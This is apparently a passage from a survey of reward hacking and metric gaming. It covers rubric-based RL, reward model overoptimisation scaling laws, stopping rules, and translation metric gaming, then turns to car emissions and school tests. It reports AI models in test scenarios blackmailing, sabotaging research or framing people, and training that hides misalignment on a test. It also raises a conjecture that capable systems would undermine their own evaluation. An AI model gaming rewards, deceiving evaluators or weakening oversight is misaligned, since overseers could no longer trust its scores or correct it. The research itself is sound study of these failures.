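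The researchers' explanation is that some tasks are harder than others but earn the same reward. A correct decision about how urgently a patient needs care can earn as much as a reminder to drink water, but it takes clinical reasoning that the model can't reliably do. The researchers could see this incentive before training by editing the model's answers to 300 cases. Naming a relevant item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9, less than the change from a harmless paraphrase.

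Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found a similar split after training a model on medical tasks with an accurate judge. Three leading models chose the trained model's answers over the original's on 85.8 per cent of prompts when they used the rubric, but chose the original's on 78.4 per cent without it. On seven-point scales, completeness rose by 1.07, while factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. About 90 per cent of the rubric weight rewarded answers for including something, and under 9 per cent penalised errors or unwanted content. The multi-task model predicts this pattern, though Mahmoud and colleagues call their evidence for the cause correlational.

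They blame criteria that the rubrics leave out. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* puts more of the blame on adding the items up, and tests this by keeping the wording of the criteria but grouping them so that a group earns reward only if the answer meets all of its criteria. This makes the criteria complements in the reward, so improving one is worth more when the model meets the others more often. In a group of three, if the model meets each of the other two 90 per cent of the time, independently, improving the third is rewarded at 81 per cent of the group's full weight. If it meets each of them only 20 per cent of the time, this falls to 4 per cent.

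Grouping raised the score on the physicians' criteria from 26.0 to 34.9, while making answers 42 per cent shorter raised it only to 27.1. So how the criteria are added up matters, but grouping recovered only about a third of the loss, and missing criteria could also explain much of the rest. Language models did the judging in both studies, so the sizes of the effects are less certain than their direction. In medicine, at least, judges who saw no rubric also preferred the untrained model.

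The result did not hold for every kind of task. With ordinary summed rubrics, the measure kept out of training fell by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but rose by 16.0 in writing. Nobody has established why, but one suggestion is that models trained on writing work the extra material into the text instead of appending it.

### Do tools make it worse?

Wang and Huang also argue that the problem grows as AI systems gain tools such as search and code execution. Each tool adds at least one dimension of quality, such as whether the system used it properly. Each pair of tools that interact also adds at least one, such as whether the system passed the right search result to the code. With T tools, of which a share s of pairs interact, there are at least T + s·T(T − 1)/2 dimensions. If all pairs interact, 10 tools give at least 55 dimensions and 100 tools give at least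 5,050. A team that can evaluate five dimensions per tool would cover at most 91 per cent of them with 10 tools and 10 per cent with 100. As the number of tools grows, coverage tends to zero unless spending on evaluation grows as fast as the square of that number.

One objection is that a developer can score the final result and skip the pairs. Wang and Huang reply that a single score carries only one dimension of information, but this fails because one number can depend on every dimension. The developer's own total value, Σwᵢqᵢ, is a single number, and a system that maximised it would have no distortion. The difficulty is building a final score that responds to all the dimensions in the right proportions.

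Lower coverage also doesn't always mean a larger loss, although they claim it does. If the example above has one scored dimension and all other settings stay the same, the loss of total quality falls from 5.1 per cent with 2 dimensions to 3.5 per cent with 10 and 0.5 per cent with 100. This is because the score pulls effort into only one dimension, and the others still share the remaining effort in the right proportions. The loss does grow if the score's weight rises with the number of dimensions. When the weight equals that number, the loss is 11 per cent with 2 dimensions, 45 per cent with 10 and 80 per cent with 100. The loss therefore depends on how strongly the score drives behaviour, which can't be worked out from the number of tools.

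As a direct test, Wang and Huang propose giving the same model more tools and measuring the qualities that its evaluation leaves out. They also conjecture that very capable systems would put effort into weakening the evaluation itself.

### Proxies that nobody can game

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask when a proxy is safe from gaming no matter how it is optimised. They compare policies, which are complete rules for how a system behaves. They call a proxy and a goal hackable if some change of policy raises the proxy and lowers the goal, and unhackable otherwise.

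In their example, the owner of a cleaning robot values a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen at 1 each. If the robot's reward counts only the attic, the pair formed by the owner's values and that reward is hackable, because the robot gets more reward for cleaning the attic alone than for cleaning the other two rooms, even though the owner would prefer the two rooms. If the reward counts the attic and the bedroom, the pair is unhackable, because ignoring the kitchen can create ties but can't reverse the owner's ranking of any two outcomes.

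That safety depends on the robot either always cleaning a room or never cleaning it. If it can clean a room on only some days, the proxy can mislead. Cleaning only the attic, on half the days, earns an average of 0.5 on both the proxy and the goal. Cleaning only the kitchen, every day, earns 0 on the proxy and 1 on the goal. Switching from the second policy to the first therefore raises the proxy score and lowers the goal score.

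Skalse and colleagues prove that this is general. If a system can vary its policy freely, even within a small range, an unhackable proxy must rank all policies exactly as the goal does, unless one of the two is constant. Average reward is linear in how often a policy takes each action in each situation, so if the proxy and the goal disagree about a trade-off, some small change in policy will raise the proxy and lower the goal. Considering only policies that already do well on the proxy doesn't prevent this. With a finite list of policies, though, a useful unhackable proxy that differs from the goal always exists.

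The condition is so restrictive because a single reversal violates it, however small or unlikely. A robot that ended climate change but left the dishes dirty would count as a reversal, but no robot will find that policy while learning to wash dishes. OpenAI's summarisation reward models, which remained useful up to around 10 nats, were almost certainly hackable in this sense. Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable proxy is far from certain to be hacked.

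*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a less strict definition for proxies that correlate with the true reward under a system's starting policy. According to *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), such a proxy is hackable if the policy that maximises it earns less true reward than the starting policy. This is closer to what a developer wants to know, which is whether optimising the proxy will make things worse than they are now.

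### When maximising a proxy does harm

Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* uses a 2020 model by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell to examine when optimising a proxy takes resources away from what the proxy leaves out. In the model, the world has several features, each with a lowest possible level. Raising any feature uses up limited resources, and the proxy depends on only some of the features. Maximising the proxy therefore drives every omitted feature to its lowest level, because lowering it frees resources to raise the proxy further.

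This needn't be bad, since the omitted features may not matter much. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell used a condition called compactness to show that the harm becomes arbitrarily large if the lowest levels of those features are low enough. Neth objects that the real lowest levels may not be that low. The compactness condition also excludes any goal with a limit to how bad things can get, although maximising a proxy can do harm in those cases too.

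Neth offers two replacements:

- Minimal Balance: in the best achievable state, at least one omitted feature is above its lowest level. Maximising the proxy then misses the best state.
- Actual Balance: some omitted feature is above its lowest level today, and every achievable state with that feature at its lowest is worse than today's. Maximising the proxy then eventually leaves things worse than doing nothing.

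Suppose total value is happiness x plus beauty y, neither can go below 0, and resources limit them to 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. The best state has both at about 3.32, for a total of about 6.64. Maximising happiness alone leaves x at about 4.25 and y at 0. If x and y both started at 3, the total falls from 6 to about 4.25. If both started at 2, the total rises from 4 to about 4.25, even though beauty falls to 0. Minimal Balance holds in both cases, but Actual Balance holds only in the first.

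Actual Balance assumes that the kind of state where maximisation ends is worse than the present, which is close to assuming the conclusion. It is useful as a prompt to check whether losing an omitted feature entirely would outweigh any gain in the proxy. The model also leaves out complements, since lowering an omitted feature always frees resources. For example, if curious pupils learn basic skills faster, a school that maximised test scores would have a reason to keep some curiosity.

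Neth's results concern only the end of the process, so they don't give a rate of decline or rule out that optimising the proxy could do good for a long time first. One remedy Neth considers is to stop optimising when the goal begins to fall and then look for a better proxy. That requires a way to tell that the goal is falling without relying on the proxy, and the damage may take time to show.

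## Reward models under measured amounts of optimisation

Stopping optimisation before performance on the goal falls requires knowing how that performance changes with optimisation pressure. Measuring this with human judges is expensive, because the differences are small and each point on the curve needs many judgements. To avoid this cost, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used a model instead of human judges.

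Gao and colleagues took a reward model with 6 billion parameters and treated its score, the gold reward, as the goal. They used this gold model to label the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict those labels. They used each smaller model as a proxy metric and optimised a language model against it, by best-of-n or by reinforcement learning. They also recorded the gold score but did not use it in the optimisation.

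As optimisation increased, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and then fell. Overoptimisation is the range beyond that peak. One test question was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The answer that a small proxy scored highest was "A sponge" among 10 attempts and one about a tornado among 100. The tornado answer had a higher proxy score (0.90 against 0.23) but a far lower gold score (−0.34 against 0.48). Results for single questions are erratic like this, and the smooth curves appear only in averages over many questions.

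### Where the curves peak

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence, and R the gain in gold score over the original model. Gao and colleagues found that these formulas fit:

- Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

The constants α and β differ between the two methods and between proxies. Roughly, α is how fast the gold score climbs and β is how strongly it bends back down. The peak is where the slope is zero. For best-of-n the slope is α − 2βd, and for reinforcement learning it is α − β − β ln d, which gives:

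| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| d at the peak | α/(2β) | e^(α/β − 1) |
| KL divergence at the peak | α²/(4β²) | e^(2α/β − 2) |
| Gold gain at the peak | α²/(4β) | β·e^(α/β − 1) |
| KL divergence where the gain is back to zero | 4 times the peak's | 7.4 times the peak's |

(A caption in the paper gives α/(2β) as the maximum best-of-n score, but that is the value of d at which the maximum occurs.)

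If α is 1 and β is 0.2, the gain from best-of-n peaks at 1.25, at a KL divergence of 6.25 nats, or about 1,400 attempts. The gain would fall to zero at 25 nats, but that would take about 200 billion attempts, so nobody would see it with best-of-n. Halving β doubles the gain at the peak and quadruples the KL divergence there. Since d² is the KL divergence, the term βd² lowers the gold score by β points per nat.

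Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data up to 1,000 attempts, and it then predicted the results up to 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula is less reliable. Its slope is infinite at d = 0, so it probably fails for very light optimisation.

Gao and colleagues attribute the two constants to different failures. Independent normal errors can lower α but can't produce a peak. They think the fall after the peak, and so most of β, comes from answers unlike any in the reward model's training data, which is the extremal variant of Goodhart's law.

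### The KL divergence of best-of-n

The usual formula for the KL divergence between best-of-n sampling and the original model, ln n − (n − 1)/n, follows from ranking all possible answers by proxy score. Let u be the share of the original model's answers that score lower than a given answer. For a single random answer, u is uniform between 0 and 1, so its density is 1. For the best of n answers, its density is n·u^(n−1). The KL divergence is the average, over best-of-n answers, of the logarithm of the second density divided by the first, which is ln n + (n − 1) × (the average of ln u). The average of ln u is −1/n, which gives the formula.

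This derivation assumes that attempts never tie. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, prove that the formula is in general an upper bound. If a model gives one of two answers with equal probability, the furthest that choosing the better one can move it is ln 2, or 0.69 nats, however many attempts it makes. The formula gives 5.9 nats for 1,000 attempts. The error is negligible when n² times the probability of the most likely answer is far below 1. This is usually true of long free-text answers, but the formula can greatly overstate the pressure for multiple-choice or one-word answers.

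### Model size, data and KL penalties

Larger proxies withstood optimisation better. For best-of-n, both constants, α and β, changed smoothly with the logarithm of the proxy's size. For reinforcement learning, α was nearly the same at every size and only β fell as the proxy got larger.

More training data also helped, though the trend was less regular. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Training on the same 2,000 comparisons four times made no difference, whereas training on 8,000 different comparisons gave a much better gold score.

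The size of the model being optimised mattered less than Gao and colleagues expected. They tested only two sizes, 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger model gained less because it started from better answers, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence and had almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores.

Developers often add a KL divergence penalty to the reward, hoping to prevent overoptimisation. In these experiments the penalty raised the proxy score at a given KL divergence but not the gold score. Its effect on the gold score was like that of stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend heavily on their training settings.

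Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to reach the peak gold score and to pass it. The two methods looked much more alike when Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead of KL divergence, though reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak.

Another possible remedy is to collect new comparisons during training and build a new reward model each time. If α and β stay the same in every round and the distances d add up, splitting the training into k rounds adds βd ln k to the gold score. At the distance where a single round peaks, the gain is βd, and four rounds would multiply that gain by 2.4. This result is calculated from the fitted curve. Gao and colleagues did not test it, and they expect the calculation to fail when the rounds become too short.

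### Training without a separate reward model

Some newer methods skip the reward model and train the language model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The best known is Direct Preference Optimization (DPO). In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested DPO and two variants, IPO and SLiC, on summarising Reddit posts. They trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters with seven strengths of KL constraint. Instead of a gold score, they used how often GPT-4 preferred a model's summary to one written by a person.

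Performance again rose and then fell. Under loose constraints, it often peaked a quarter of the way through the first pass over the data. The decline began before any example had been repeated, so memorising repeated examples can't explain it. The smallest model began to overoptimise almost immediately, while the largest, trained with IPO, showed little or no decline.

Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted these results well, but a quadratic in d, the shape of their best-of-n curve, fitted about equally well. The evidence for a hump is therefore stronger than the evidence for either formula.

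Rafailov and colleagues attribute the decline to the training objective, which doesn't fully determine how likely the model is to give each answer. DPO rewards a model for making the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. A model can do this while making both less likely and moving the lost probability to answers that appear in no comparison. In their simplest example, the data contain two contradictory verdicts on the same pair of answers. A model can satisfy the objective by splitting the probability evenly between the two answers, or by nearly always giving a third answer that nobody has judged. When they trained a small network on an artificial task, all three methods moved substantial probability to sequences outside the data.

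The usual training statistics did not predict the quality of the summaries. Among models of the same size, accuracy at telling preferred from rejected answers had no visible relation to it.

### How much pressure the data can support

Gao and colleagues found no clean law for the amount of training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. If M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and K is the KL divergence in nats, the achievable gain in gold score grows roughly as

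√(min{ln M, K}).

While K is below about ln M, more optimisation raises the gold score. Beyond that, the data are the limit.

The proof of the upper limit has two parts. The first, on optimisation pressure, shows that if answers' gold scores are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, a system that moves K nats from its starting point can gain at most σ√(2K), even if it knows the scores perfectly.

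The second part concerns data. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers. In the model, the data give no information about any other answer, so choosing an answer outside the data gives an average result. An optimiser can therefore do no better than the best answer in the data. If a share p of all answers is relevant to a given prompt, that is the best of about 2pM candidates. In the normal selection model, the best of many candidates improves only as the square root of the logarithm of their number, and the exact limit is σ√(2 ln(1 + 2pM)).

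This is why more preference data adds so little safe optimisation pressure. Ten times as many comparisons can cover at most ten times as many answers, which supports ten times as many attempts in best-of-n, but that adds only 2.3 nats. Each extra nat also adds less to the gain than the one before. With σ = 1 and every answer relevant, the limit on the gain rises by 38 per cent, from 3.9 to 5.4, when the number of comparisons rises from 1,000 to a million.

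Even the 2.3 nats may be optimistic. To show that gains of this order are achievable, Aouad and colleagues use the M comparisons to rank a small set of about √(2M) answers completely. With that design, ten times the data adds only about 1.15 nats. Their rule that K should grow with ln(pM) therefore gives only a rate of growth, and a developer would still have to find the safe budget by experiment.

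Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. The gold model judged up to 300 pairs of answers to each of 1,000 prompts from public chatbot conversations, giving between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They then ran best-of-n with up to 8,192 attempts, about 8 nats, on 128 new prompts and recorded the highest average gold gain for each proxy.

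For the smallest proxy, a straight line in √(ln M) explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80.3 per cent for a line in √M and 57.1 per cent for a line in M. The fit was nearly as good for the larger proxies, and also when an idealised form of reinforcement learning replaced best-of-n. Adding realistic noise that reversed a third of the labels reduced the variation explained only slightly, to about 95 or 96 per cent.

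The results clearly rule out growth in proportion to M or √M. They distinguish much less clearly between √(ln M) and ln M, which explained 99.0 per cent of the variation for the smallest proxy. Between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, ln M only doubles, from 6.4 to 12.6, and over that range √(ln M) is almost a linear function of ln M. Statistical tests favoured √(ln M) for the two larger proxies with clean labels, but not for the smallest.

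The data also support the formula better than the explanation behind it. In the proof, answers outside the comparisons are worth only the average, but every test prompt in the experiments was new, so the whole gain came from generalising to answers the comparisons didn't include. The parameter p represents this generalisation, but nobody has measured it.

The theory also predicts that the gold score levels off rather than peaking and then falling. The proxy in the proof is the best possible estimate given the comparisons, and optimising such an estimate harder can't lower the expected gold score. The score can fall only if the proxy is overconfident about unfamiliar answers. More data may reduce that overconfidence, but the law doesn't predict by how much.

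### When the gold reward is also a model

The main limitation of all these experiments is that the gold score comes from a model. The curves show two scorers diverging, which indicates harm only if the gold model is right. For example, in the riddle about holes, the best of 30,000 attempts was an answer about a pothole, which the gold model scored at 0.55, higher than the 0.48 it gave the sponge answer.

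The gold model's errors can hide the harm from optimisation or exaggerate it. If the gold and proxy models both overrate long answers, both scores rise as answers get longer and the curve shows no harm. Gao and colleagues used the GPT-3 architecture for all their gold and proxy models, and they give correlation between reward models as a reason why their results might not carry over to people. Aouad and colleagues used different model families for gold and proxy, which should reduce shared errors without removing them. But strong optimisation also produces answers unfamiliar to the gold model, so some of the measured decline may be due to the gold model's errors.

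*From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) avoids the problem by using a goal that a program can check. It ran best-of-n on school mathematics questions with known answers, using a 3-billion-parameter model and a general reward model trained on people's preferences. Accuracy peaked at 79.3 per cent and fell to 71.5 per cent at 512 attempts. On a set of harder reasoning tasks, it fell from 17.3 to 1.7 per cent. So the hump is not just an artefact of using one model to grade another.

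They also tested a correction that lowers the score of unusual answers. A small network learns to predict the reward model's internal activity on typical answers, and its prediction error on a new answer becomes the penalty. With the correction, accuracy on the mathematics questions peaked at 82.6 per cent and was still 81.1 per cent at 512 attempts. Choosing answers by the penalty alone gave a peak of 81.3 per cent. This was higher than the reward model achieved alone, which suggests that the reward model was a poor proxy for correctness to begin with. With a reward model built for mathematics, accuracy might peak after many more attempts.

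### Rules for when to stop

A developer who can get some true scores can look for the peak in true score directly. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) does this for best-of-n, using a single sample of answers with both proxy and true scores. The method ranks the answers by proxy score, with the rank u scaled from 0 (lowest) to 1 (highest). Best-of-n only changes how often each rank is selected, so averaging the true scores with weights n·u^(n−1) estimates the expected true score for any n. The best n is where this estimate stops rising.

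They also state a theorem that, as n grows, the expected true score either rises throughout, falls throughout, rises and then falls, or falls and then rises.

The theorem is too strong as stated. Suppose an answer is worth 1 if its proxy score ranks between the 50th and 90th percentiles or in the top 0.1 per cent, and is otherwise worthless. Under best-of-n, the expected value is 0.40 at n = 1 and 0.61 at n = 3, falls to 0.05 at around n = 45, and rises to 0.63 at n = 1,000. The theorem holds for best-of-n if true quality changes direction at most once as the proxy rank rises. Without that assumption, the first peak may not be the highest, so a developer should compute the whole curve.

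*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) offers a rule that needs no true scores while the optimiser is running. The rule comes from a geometric explanation of why the score on the true goal starts to fall. The paper describes a system's behaviour by how often it takes each action in each situation, so every possible behaviour is a point in a many-sided solid. The proxy and the goal are each a direction in that space.

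A walker wants to go east but has a compass that points 60 degrees north of east. Each metre walked in that direction takes the walker half a metre east. Then the walker meets a wall that runs 60 degrees north of west. Each metre walked along the wall still takes the walker half a metre in the compass's direction, but it also takes the walker half a metre back west. In the real problem, a wall is a limit, such as an action that the system has already stopped taking altogether.

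The stopping rule uses only the rate of progress on the proxy. If the system moves at an angle φ to the proxy, the proxy rises at cos φ times its fastest possible rate. A goal within θ of the proxy could be up to φ + θ from the direction of movement, so it could fall once φ + θ exceeds 90 degrees. This happens when cos φ is less than sin θ, so the system should stop when progress on the proxy drops below sin θ times the fastest rate. For the walker, sin 60° is 0.87 and progress along the wall is 0.5, so the walker should stop at the wall. If the proxy were known to be within 10 degrees of the goal, the walker could continue until progress fell to 0.17.

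Karwowski and colleagues tested this in small simulated worlds, such as grids of up to 14 by 14 squares. Without the rule, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 per cent of 30,400 cases. That share depends on how they generated the proxies, which were blends of the true reward and a random one. The rule prevented the fall every time, but it also lost 10 to 44 per cent of the reward on average, depending on the type of world. It stops optimisation as soon as the reward might fall for any goal within θ, even though the reward would have kept rising for most of those goals.

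The guarantee also depends on knowing θ. If the goal is further from the proxy than the developer assumed, the rule may allow as much harm as having no rule. Estimating θ takes some true scores or expert judgements, so the developer still has to measure the goal, but does so before training.

### Very large outcome spaces

All these experiments stay within a limited range of answers or simulated moves. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) consider a highly capable agent that can bring about a vast number of outcomes and maximises a fixed proxy that scores only outcomes. An outcome that the data don't cover is usually much worse than the status quo in this setting, whereas an uncovered answer in Aouad and colleagues' model is average. A robot with random settings falls over and does little damage, while an extremely capable robot pursuing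 an arbitrary goal might rearrange the world into something useless to people.

Marklund and colleagues prove a lower limit on how much information the proxy must contain about the true goal for the agent to stay above a safety threshold. The limit is roughly the number of bits needed to identify one safe outcome, multiplied by the number of safe outcomes the designer would have to list before reaching one the agent can bring about. For an agent that maintains software, they suggest that describing one outcome might take terabytes and that the list might need millions or billions of entries.

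The limit depends on how rare safe outcomes are. In the simplest case, suppose one outcome in 1,000 is safe, any given outcome is attainable with a probability of one in a million, and the designer wants a safe result at least half the time. The limit is then about 4 million bits, or half a megabyte, which is easy to supply. If only one outcome in 2^1,000,000 were safe, the limit would be about 60 gigabytes.

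The main theorem also assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent. Marklund and colleagues extend it to groups of similar outcomes, with one value per group, and argue that the limit could stay very large. But they still treat the groups as independent, and real reward models generalise more widely than that.

They find that limited pressure can still help, a result they call "Goldilocks' Law". For any amount of information, however small, some proxy and some level of pressure give a better expected result than using no information. The theorem doesn't guarantee this for whichever proxy a developer has, and it gives no way to find the right level of pressure without measuring the goal.

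## The same quality measured with and without pressure

Researchers can repeat the comparison of M3 with M1 wherever two measures of the same quality exist and somebody is optimising only one of them. No two measures agree exactly, so a gap between them at a single moment is weak evidence of gaming. A gap that widens when the optimisation starts is stronger evidence, provided that drift doesn't explain the change.

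AI experiments can largely exclude drift, because researchers can run the same model on the same inputs with and without the optimisation. They can't do this with a school system or a car industry, so evidence from institutions needs more care.

### Choosing translations by their score

Machine translation has many automatic metrics that measure the same quality. COMET and BLEURT are neural networks that predict how people would rate a translation. BLEU and chrF are simpler and count the word or character sequences that a translation shares with one written by a person.

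*Adding Chocolate to MINT* (Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2025) studied what happens when developers use the same metric, or a related one, both to build a translation system and to evaluate it. It compared a baseline of greedy decoding, in which the model always writes the most likely next word, with minimum Bayes risk decoding, which is similar to best-of-n. In the second method, the model produces 20 candidate translations of a sentence. The metric scores each candidate against the others, as if the others were correct translations, and the candidate with the highest average score becomes the output. Picking one candidate out of 20 is light pressure, at most ln 20, or about 3 nats.

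These results are for a 7-billion-parameter model translating from English to Chinese, where the effects were strongest. Higher scores are better on all four metrics.

| Method | COMET | BLEURT | chrF | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 87.22 | 72.89 | 43.23 | 44.46 |
| Choosing by COMET | 88.38 | 72.55 | 39.75 | 40.21 |
| Choosing by BLEURT | 87.06 | 74.33 | 38.91 | 39.14 |

Choosing by either COMET or BLEURT raised the metric used and lowered the other three. Drift can't explain this, because the model and the test sentences were the same in every row.

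The drops in chrF and BLEU don't prove that the translations got worse, since both metrics penalise correct translations that use different words from the reference. Pombal and colleagues therefore checked how often COMET and chrF agree when no metric has influenced the output. They replaced the 7-billion-parameter model with a 70-billion-parameter one, using greedy decoding for both. On more than 70 per cent of sentences, the two metrics agreed on whether the translation had improved.

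When Pombal and colleagues instead kept the smaller model and chose by COMET, agreement fell to about 63 per cent, and many more sentences scored higher on COMET and lower on chrF. Sentences whose chrF didn't change gained almost 2 COMET points on average. According to a published conversion table, a lead of that size means people would prefer the new system about 95 per cent of the time. The researchers reject that reading because the table applies to systems that were not optimised for COMET.

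Comparing COMET scores with human ratings showed the same distortion. Pombal and colleagues used data from the 2024 round of WMT, an annual translation competition. They compared GPT-4, which human raters had placed first for English to Chinese, with a 70-billion-parameter system that chose its outputs by COMET. They measured both against four other systems that had not used COMET. Given how COMET scores and human ratings were related for GPT-4, the 70-billion-parameter system's COMET scores were too high for its human ratings. In the competition, a system that chose by COMET came first on automatic metrics in all 11 language pairs, but not in the human rankings.

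Evaluating with a different metric, the usual precaution, often fails. COMET and BLEURT have similar designs and training data, and their scores for individual sentences correlate at 0.75. In the other three language directions that Pombal and colleagues tested, choosing by either metric raised scores on both, so a developer who chose by COMET and checked with BLEURT would have seen what looked like independent confirmation. Pombal and colleagues also propose a way to correct an inflated metric using several others.

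Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024), in *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, tested this more directly, using human raters. They had Gemini 1.0 Pro produce 128 candidate translations of each passage. Choosing by MetricX, a neural metric that estimates how serious the errors are, cut the average MetricX score from 1.58 to 0.66 across 14 language pairs. Several other neural metrics improved too. Human raters marked the errors in 400 passages for each of six language pairs, with the same person rating every version of a given passage. In these ratings, choosing by a single metric was no better than greedy decoding. Kovacs and colleagues suggest that the metrics favour fluent but inaccurate translations.

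Choosing by score can still improve translations. Earlier studies cited in both papers found that people preferred translations chosen this way to greedy ones. In the Google experiment, translations chosen by their average rank across many metrics also got significantly better ratings from the raters than greedy ones. But the metric exaggerated the gain in both studies, whether or not quality actually improved.

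The effect was weaker when the metric was used only to select training data. Pombal and colleagues trained small models on 80,000 examples from a pool of 10 million, either picked at random or ranked highest by one of three metrics. Filtering by CometKiwi, a version of COMET that needs no reference translation, improved scores on all nine metrics they checked and raised BLEU from 21.70 to 26.16. Although the filter kept fewer than one example in a hundred, it selected training examples and not the model's own outputs, which probably explains the smaller distortion.

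Even so, each metric ranked the model trained on its own selection first:

| Filtered by | CometKiwi | xCOMET | MetricX (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CometKiwi | 73.0 | 73.2 | 2.59 |
| xCOMET | 68.5 | 74.8 | 3.30 |
| MetricX | 72.1 | 73.8 | 2.44 |

The metrics were therefore good enough to show that filtering beats random selection, but not to show which filter was best. Large differences can still be meaningful under pressure that makes small ones meaningless, and models have kept their rankings on some public benchmarks when researchers wrote new questions.

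### Training on cases that resemble the test

A safety test can become uninformative in a similar way. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. One test puts a model in fictional situations where it has a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it, such as blackmailing an engineer, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. The score is the share of cases in which the model takes the unethical option.

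The researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 directly on similar situations, using about 10,000 generated examples in which the model behaved well. The rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22 to 15 per cent. They then produced better examples, in which the model also explained its ethical reasons, and the rate fell to about 3 per cent. With nearly three times as much of this data, it fell to about 1 per cent.

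Judged by this test, the problem was almost solved, but training on test-like cases did not improve results on Anthropic's separate automated audit, which covered a wider range of misbehaviour. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much overall.

A very different dataset, about one twenty-eighth the size of the largest one, produced the same improvement on the original test. In it, a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice, but the model is never in a position to blackmail anyone. The model trained on this data also had the best overall result in the separate audit. Two models could therefore have nearly the same low score on the test and behave differently elsewhere.

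Drift is an implausible explanation here too, since the compared models had the same starting point and took the same tests. But the test and the audit measure overlapping but different qualities. The low score was accurate for the situations in the test, where the model did misbehave less, but it would be a mistake to treat it as evidence about other situations. The audit was also automated and covered a limited set of failures, so it could have missed some improvement.

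The advice data was probably selected to some extent for its test score, because Kutasov and colleagues used the test to compare many versions of their datasets. This is much weaker pressure than training on near-copies of the test. The separate audit is better evidence than the test score that the improvement was general.

Anthropic's released models fit the same pattern, though less clearly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on situations similar to the test and almost never resorted to blackmail in it. In situations very different from those it was trained on, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training. The two models differ in many other ways, so this comparison can't show that the training caused the difference.

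### Car emissions before and after the targets

European car ratings provide the same measure before and after the pressure increased, which most institutional cases lack. Carmakers had long published fuel consumption figures from a standard laboratory test. Before 2007, these appeared in advertising and on labels, but no European policy depended directly on them. The EU announced limits on carbon emissions in 2007, passed them into law in 2009 and phased them in from 2012 to 2015. Carbon emissions are calculated directly from fuel consumption, so the limits gave every manufacturer a strong reason to lower the laboratory figure. Several countries also began to tax cars by their emissions.

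*Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?* (Reynaert and Sallee, 2019) compares the official figures with fuel use on the road. It uses records from a Dutch fuel card company covering about 266,000 drivers and 24 million fill-ups between 2004 and 2015. Drivers entered their odometer reading when they paid for fuel. They had no stake in the carmakers' ratings, and most drove company cars.

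Real fuel consumption was about 12 per cent above the official figure for cars released around 1998 and almost 55 per cent above it for cars released in 2014. Average official consumption fell from 6.2 litres per 100 kilometres for 2006 models to under 4 for 2014 models, while consumption on the road fell only from 6.5 to 5.9 between 2008 and 2014. Reynaert and Sallee calculate that about 65 per cent of the apparent improvement since the policy began was false.

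Manufacturers had several ways to do this without breaking an explicit rule. They paid the laboratories that ran the tests, and could submit cars with taped seams, over-inflated tyres and no side mirrors. They could also fit technology that saved more fuel in the test than on the road.

Several kinds of drift could also have widened the gap, and Reynaert and Sallee checked the main ones:

- Traffic, weather and driving habits change over time. Comparing cars of different release years driven in the same month, and adjusting for the model and type of fuel, still left 2014 cars with a gap about 41 percentage points wider than that of the oldest cars.
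- Older cars may use fuel differently. Allowing for age reduced the increase to about 34 points. This estimate assumes that cars released before 2006 did not differ by release year, because age, release year and date can't all be separated without some such assumption.
- People may drive less carefully when fuel costs them less. Diesel cars are about 30 per cent more efficient than petrol cars, so their gap should then have grown faster, but it didn't.
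- The same extra fuel use is a larger percentage of a smaller official figure. But the gap also grew in litres.

Drift therefore explains at most a modest part of the increase. The main weakness is that every manufacturer faced the new policy at about the same time, so there is no unaffected group for comparison. The gap grew at all ten of the brands with the most data. Some of the growth could come from engines that happened to do well in the laboratory, without anyone intending to mislead, but that is still metric gaming as defined here.

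### Texas schools

In the 1990s Texas reported such large gains on its state test, the Texas Assessment of Academic Skills (TAAS), that people spoke of a "Texas miracle". Pupils had to pass the test to graduate from high school, and the results affected teachers' and principals' evaluations and sometimes their pay. *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (Klein, Hamilton and colleagues, 2000) compared these gains with results from the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a national test given to samples of pupils. NAEP produces no scores for individual pupils or schools, so people in Texas schools had little to gain from raising its results.

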